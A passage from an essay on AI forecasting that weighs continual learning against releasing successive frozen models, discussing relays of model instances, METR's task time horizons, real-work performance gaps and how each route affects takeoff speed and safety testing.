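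Patel's own forecast has changed the most. Early in 2026 he would probably have put superintelligence most of a decade away. In November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to equal or surpass the best human experts in every field by 2030.

Later that month, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) repeated that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. His two positions are compatible if AI researchers can make rapid progress without these abilities and then invent them. This is close to what the *AI 2027* author had told him.

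On that view, it matters less whether most jobs need persistence than whether AI research does. Several current forecasts assume, at least implicitly, that AI research can go a long way without it:

- Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. At that point, a company would rather keep its AI researchers than a team of the world's best human ones. The forecasters relied most on a METR study that estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI.
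- OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post from September, announced that the company had built an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.
- Schulman thought AI might surpass top human experts at all intellectual work done on computers in three or four years, according to 张.

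These forecasts mainly extend recent trends, which developers achieved with models whose weights don't change during use. If research begins to depend on experience that such models can't keep, the trends could slow.

### Is there a store of unused learning?

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* (2026) argues that a model's weights and its context window are both superhuman memories, but that nothing passes from the context window to the weights. If a breakthrough in persistence connected them, the essay argues, the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, might be shorter than people expect.

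Pope thought the human leap was so large because earlier animals had wasted almost everything they learned. The overhang claim implies that deployed models now waste much of what they learn too.

The essay's case for optimism rests on two designs from Google. In Titans, a small extra network changes its own weights while the model is in use, mainly in response to surprising input. In Hope, different parts of the network update at different speeds, so the fast parts can pick up new material and the slower ones can preserve it. In one experiment, models had to learn Manchu and Kalamang, two rarely written languages, one after the other. A standard model forgot the first when it started on the second, but a version with three update speeds did almost as well as if it had learned only one language.

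These experiments used small networks. The largest that Google trained from scratch had 1.3 billion weights, though the researchers also modified an existing 8-billion-weight model. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the method probably just makes models forget a little less. Google's tests also didn't show whether Hope could pick up new skills in real use. Lead author Ali Behrouz doubted that Hope was enough for full continual learning.

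The amount of unused learning also depends on how well new models already learn from earlier ones. If developers regularly train new models on the best of what earlier ones did, the weights already contain most of the general lessons, and a breakthrough would mainly add private and local knowledge. The most learning goes unused if developers throw most of that work away. Patel expected the value of AI to jump hugely once someone solved continual learning, but he also expected companies to release a poor early version first. That would spread out some of the jump and give people plenty of warning.

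Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI forecasting on LessWrong, doubted that continual learning alone would bring AGI much sooner. In his account, pretraining gives a model broad but shallow ability. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers gives it deep ability, but only in skills that people have selected for training before release. A model that adapted to each new workplace at the shallow level would be worth far more to employers, but it wouldn't gain new deep skills unless it could notice that it lacked a skill, create suitable practice problems and train itself on them. Without this ability, he thought, continual learning wouldn't obviously lead to AGI in 2026–2028.

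One reader disagreed, expecting continual learning to greatly increase the length of tasks models could complete. The reader has a point about tasks like Patel's editing work, where early experience improves later decisions. But Nesov's argument also applies to succession. If people must design the training for every new skill, releasing models more often doesn't remove that work. In Schröder's Lua experiment, the model wrote its own practice programs, but Schröder still had to choose the skill.

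Nesov also suggested that from about 2029 there might be enough computing power to apply this deeper training to ordinary text, by rewarding a model for using reasoning to predict the next word. That could make the deep skills as general as the shallow ones. Another reader replied that a larger model would probably predict text better with the same amount of computing power.

*Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* objects to forecasts based on succession for a different reason. It argues that adding work records to each new model during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and the final training, might greatly improve coding agents but wouldn't fully automate jobs. As people gain experience, they improve their general understanding and can also recall particular events, with more detail for the important ones. The post considers compressing experience in this way indefinitely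 to be the unsolved problem.

If the post is right, succession could speed up AI research long before it replaces most office workers. Good notes might supply some of the missing detail, as described in the last section. Mowshowitz says that models with roughly current abilities would transform the economy even if they never learned continually.

### Can short-lived AIs run a relay?

A frozen model could do part of a long project in one session and leave the rest, with notes, to another instance. Forecasters disagree about how many projects can be done this way.

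In a 2025 debate about AI progress, one participant proposed a test in which Bob, a capable stranger, replaces Alice on a project without warning. If Bob can carry on after a short conversation with her and a look at her notes, future language models could probably do the project too. Many projects would fail this test because they involve many connected details specific to them, such as who is responsible for what, why the software has an odd structure, and which ideas the team has already rejected. A model can absorb such details faster than a person over a few minutes, but a person can keep absorbing them for months.

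Another participant thought projects that pass the test might be enough to speed up AI research considerably. If so, relays could start the kind of progress Patel now expects even if they couldn't run a company.

Relays also need someone to divide the work sensibly, which is hard to do in advance. Some participants in these debates cited human bureaucracies as evidence that this can work, and others as evidence of how badly it works. One pointed out that a functioning bureaucracy relies on people who ignore the official division of labour when it makes no sense. Even when a project can be divided, the worker at each handover has to know which details the next one will need. Patel gave the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which summarises its work when its context window fills up. After doing so, the agent often undid improvements they had worked hard on together, because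 the summary left out the reason for them.

The time each new instance spends catching up could limit how long a relay continues. Suppose each instance can do 27 hours' worth of human work, and needs one of those hours to catch up on every 100 hours already done. After 1,000 hours of work, catching up takes 10 of the 27 hours. After 2,700 hours, it takes all of them and the project stops. Good organisation raises this limit by letting new instances read only the parts they need. Longer sessions also raise it, so a model could take on much longer projects without any change in how it learns.

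### What a 27-hour horizon measures

METR gives a model many tasks that skilled people have also attempted, then estimates the length of task, in human time, that the model would complete half the time. Its latest results, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put this "time horizon" at up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. At that rate, it would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in just under two years.

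The growth rate of the time horizon is more certain than the horizon itself. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long each task takes people. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which the reanalysis did not test.

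Cotra's forecasts show how hard it is to judge this trend as it happens. In January 2026 she expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40. By March, Opus 4.6 had reached an estimated 12 hours, and she thought her forecast was much too cautious. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original forecast, although METR measured it on different tasks.

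A model with a 27-hour horizon may not be able to finish a longer project by working in 27-hour pieces. GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of METR's tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts wouldn't help with the tasks it always failed. If long tasks follow the same pattern, a relay would need much shorter pieces, and therefore more handovers.

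METR's tests don't measure handovers or what an experienced worker knows. Each task is self-contained and clearly specified, and the people whom models are compared with also start without background knowledge. METR likens these people to new employees or freelancers, so the results don't show how a model would compare with a colleague who has spent six months on the project. METR also doesn't count work as a long task if it splits easily into separate pieces, so solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. The results therefore show that frozen models can build on their own work within a session for longer and longer, which Patel's saxophone story might have led readers to doubt.

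Models do less well on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it.

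Results from real work are also weaker. OpenAI published figures from its own researchers in a November follow-up, also called *Research acceleration* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models.

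*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that models complete 80% of the time in real work at OpenAI and Google with estimates extrapolated from METR's chart. The estimates are 33 times as long as the real-work figure for OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one for Google. Faisal gives Naam's real-work figures as about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google.

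Patel would expect a gap like this, since work inside a company depends on local knowledge, as with the macrophage slides. But the gap doesn't prove that a lack of persistence causes it. Real assignments are often vague, some may be impossible, and many have no clear test of success. A model that learned on the job would still face those difficulties, though experience might help it deal with them.

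### Which route would be faster?

Persistence would probably shorten takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Patel argued in 2025 that if copies of a model pooled what they learned in different jobs, a single AI would in effect be learning every job in the world at once. He thought such a system might become superintelligent quite quickly, even without further algorithmic improvements.

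Successive versions of a model can also pool lessons, but with a delay. Suppose a developer releases a new version every three months, one month after its training data ends. A lesson would take an average of six weeks to enter the training data and another month to reach users. If copies instead merged what they had learned every night, they would all have the lesson within about a day. The difference matters most when each lesson depends on the one before. Quarterly releases allow four such steps a year, while nightly merging allows 365 if each merge preserves what the copies already knew.

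Greenblatt pointed out that persistence might not lead to superintelligence so quickly if learning efficiently from each experience takes a lot of computing. A company might then afford only a few copies that learn this way, or have to let them learn slowly. Privacy would also prevent copies from sharing much of what they learn inside companies.

One route could also lead to the other. Frozen models could speed up AI research for a few years as better successors replace them, and that research could then produce a good method for continual learning. Progress would be gradual at first and then accelerate. A forecaster who saw only the gradual part might wrongly conclude that succession rules out a sudden jump.

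The routes also differ in how much time they leave for safety testing. With succession, a developer can test each frozen version before releasing it. Transformer reported that the computer scientist Yejin Choi warned that safety tests may no longer be valid if a model keeps learning after release. Hourly releases would create almost the same problem, since a developer would have very little time to test each version before the next replaced it.
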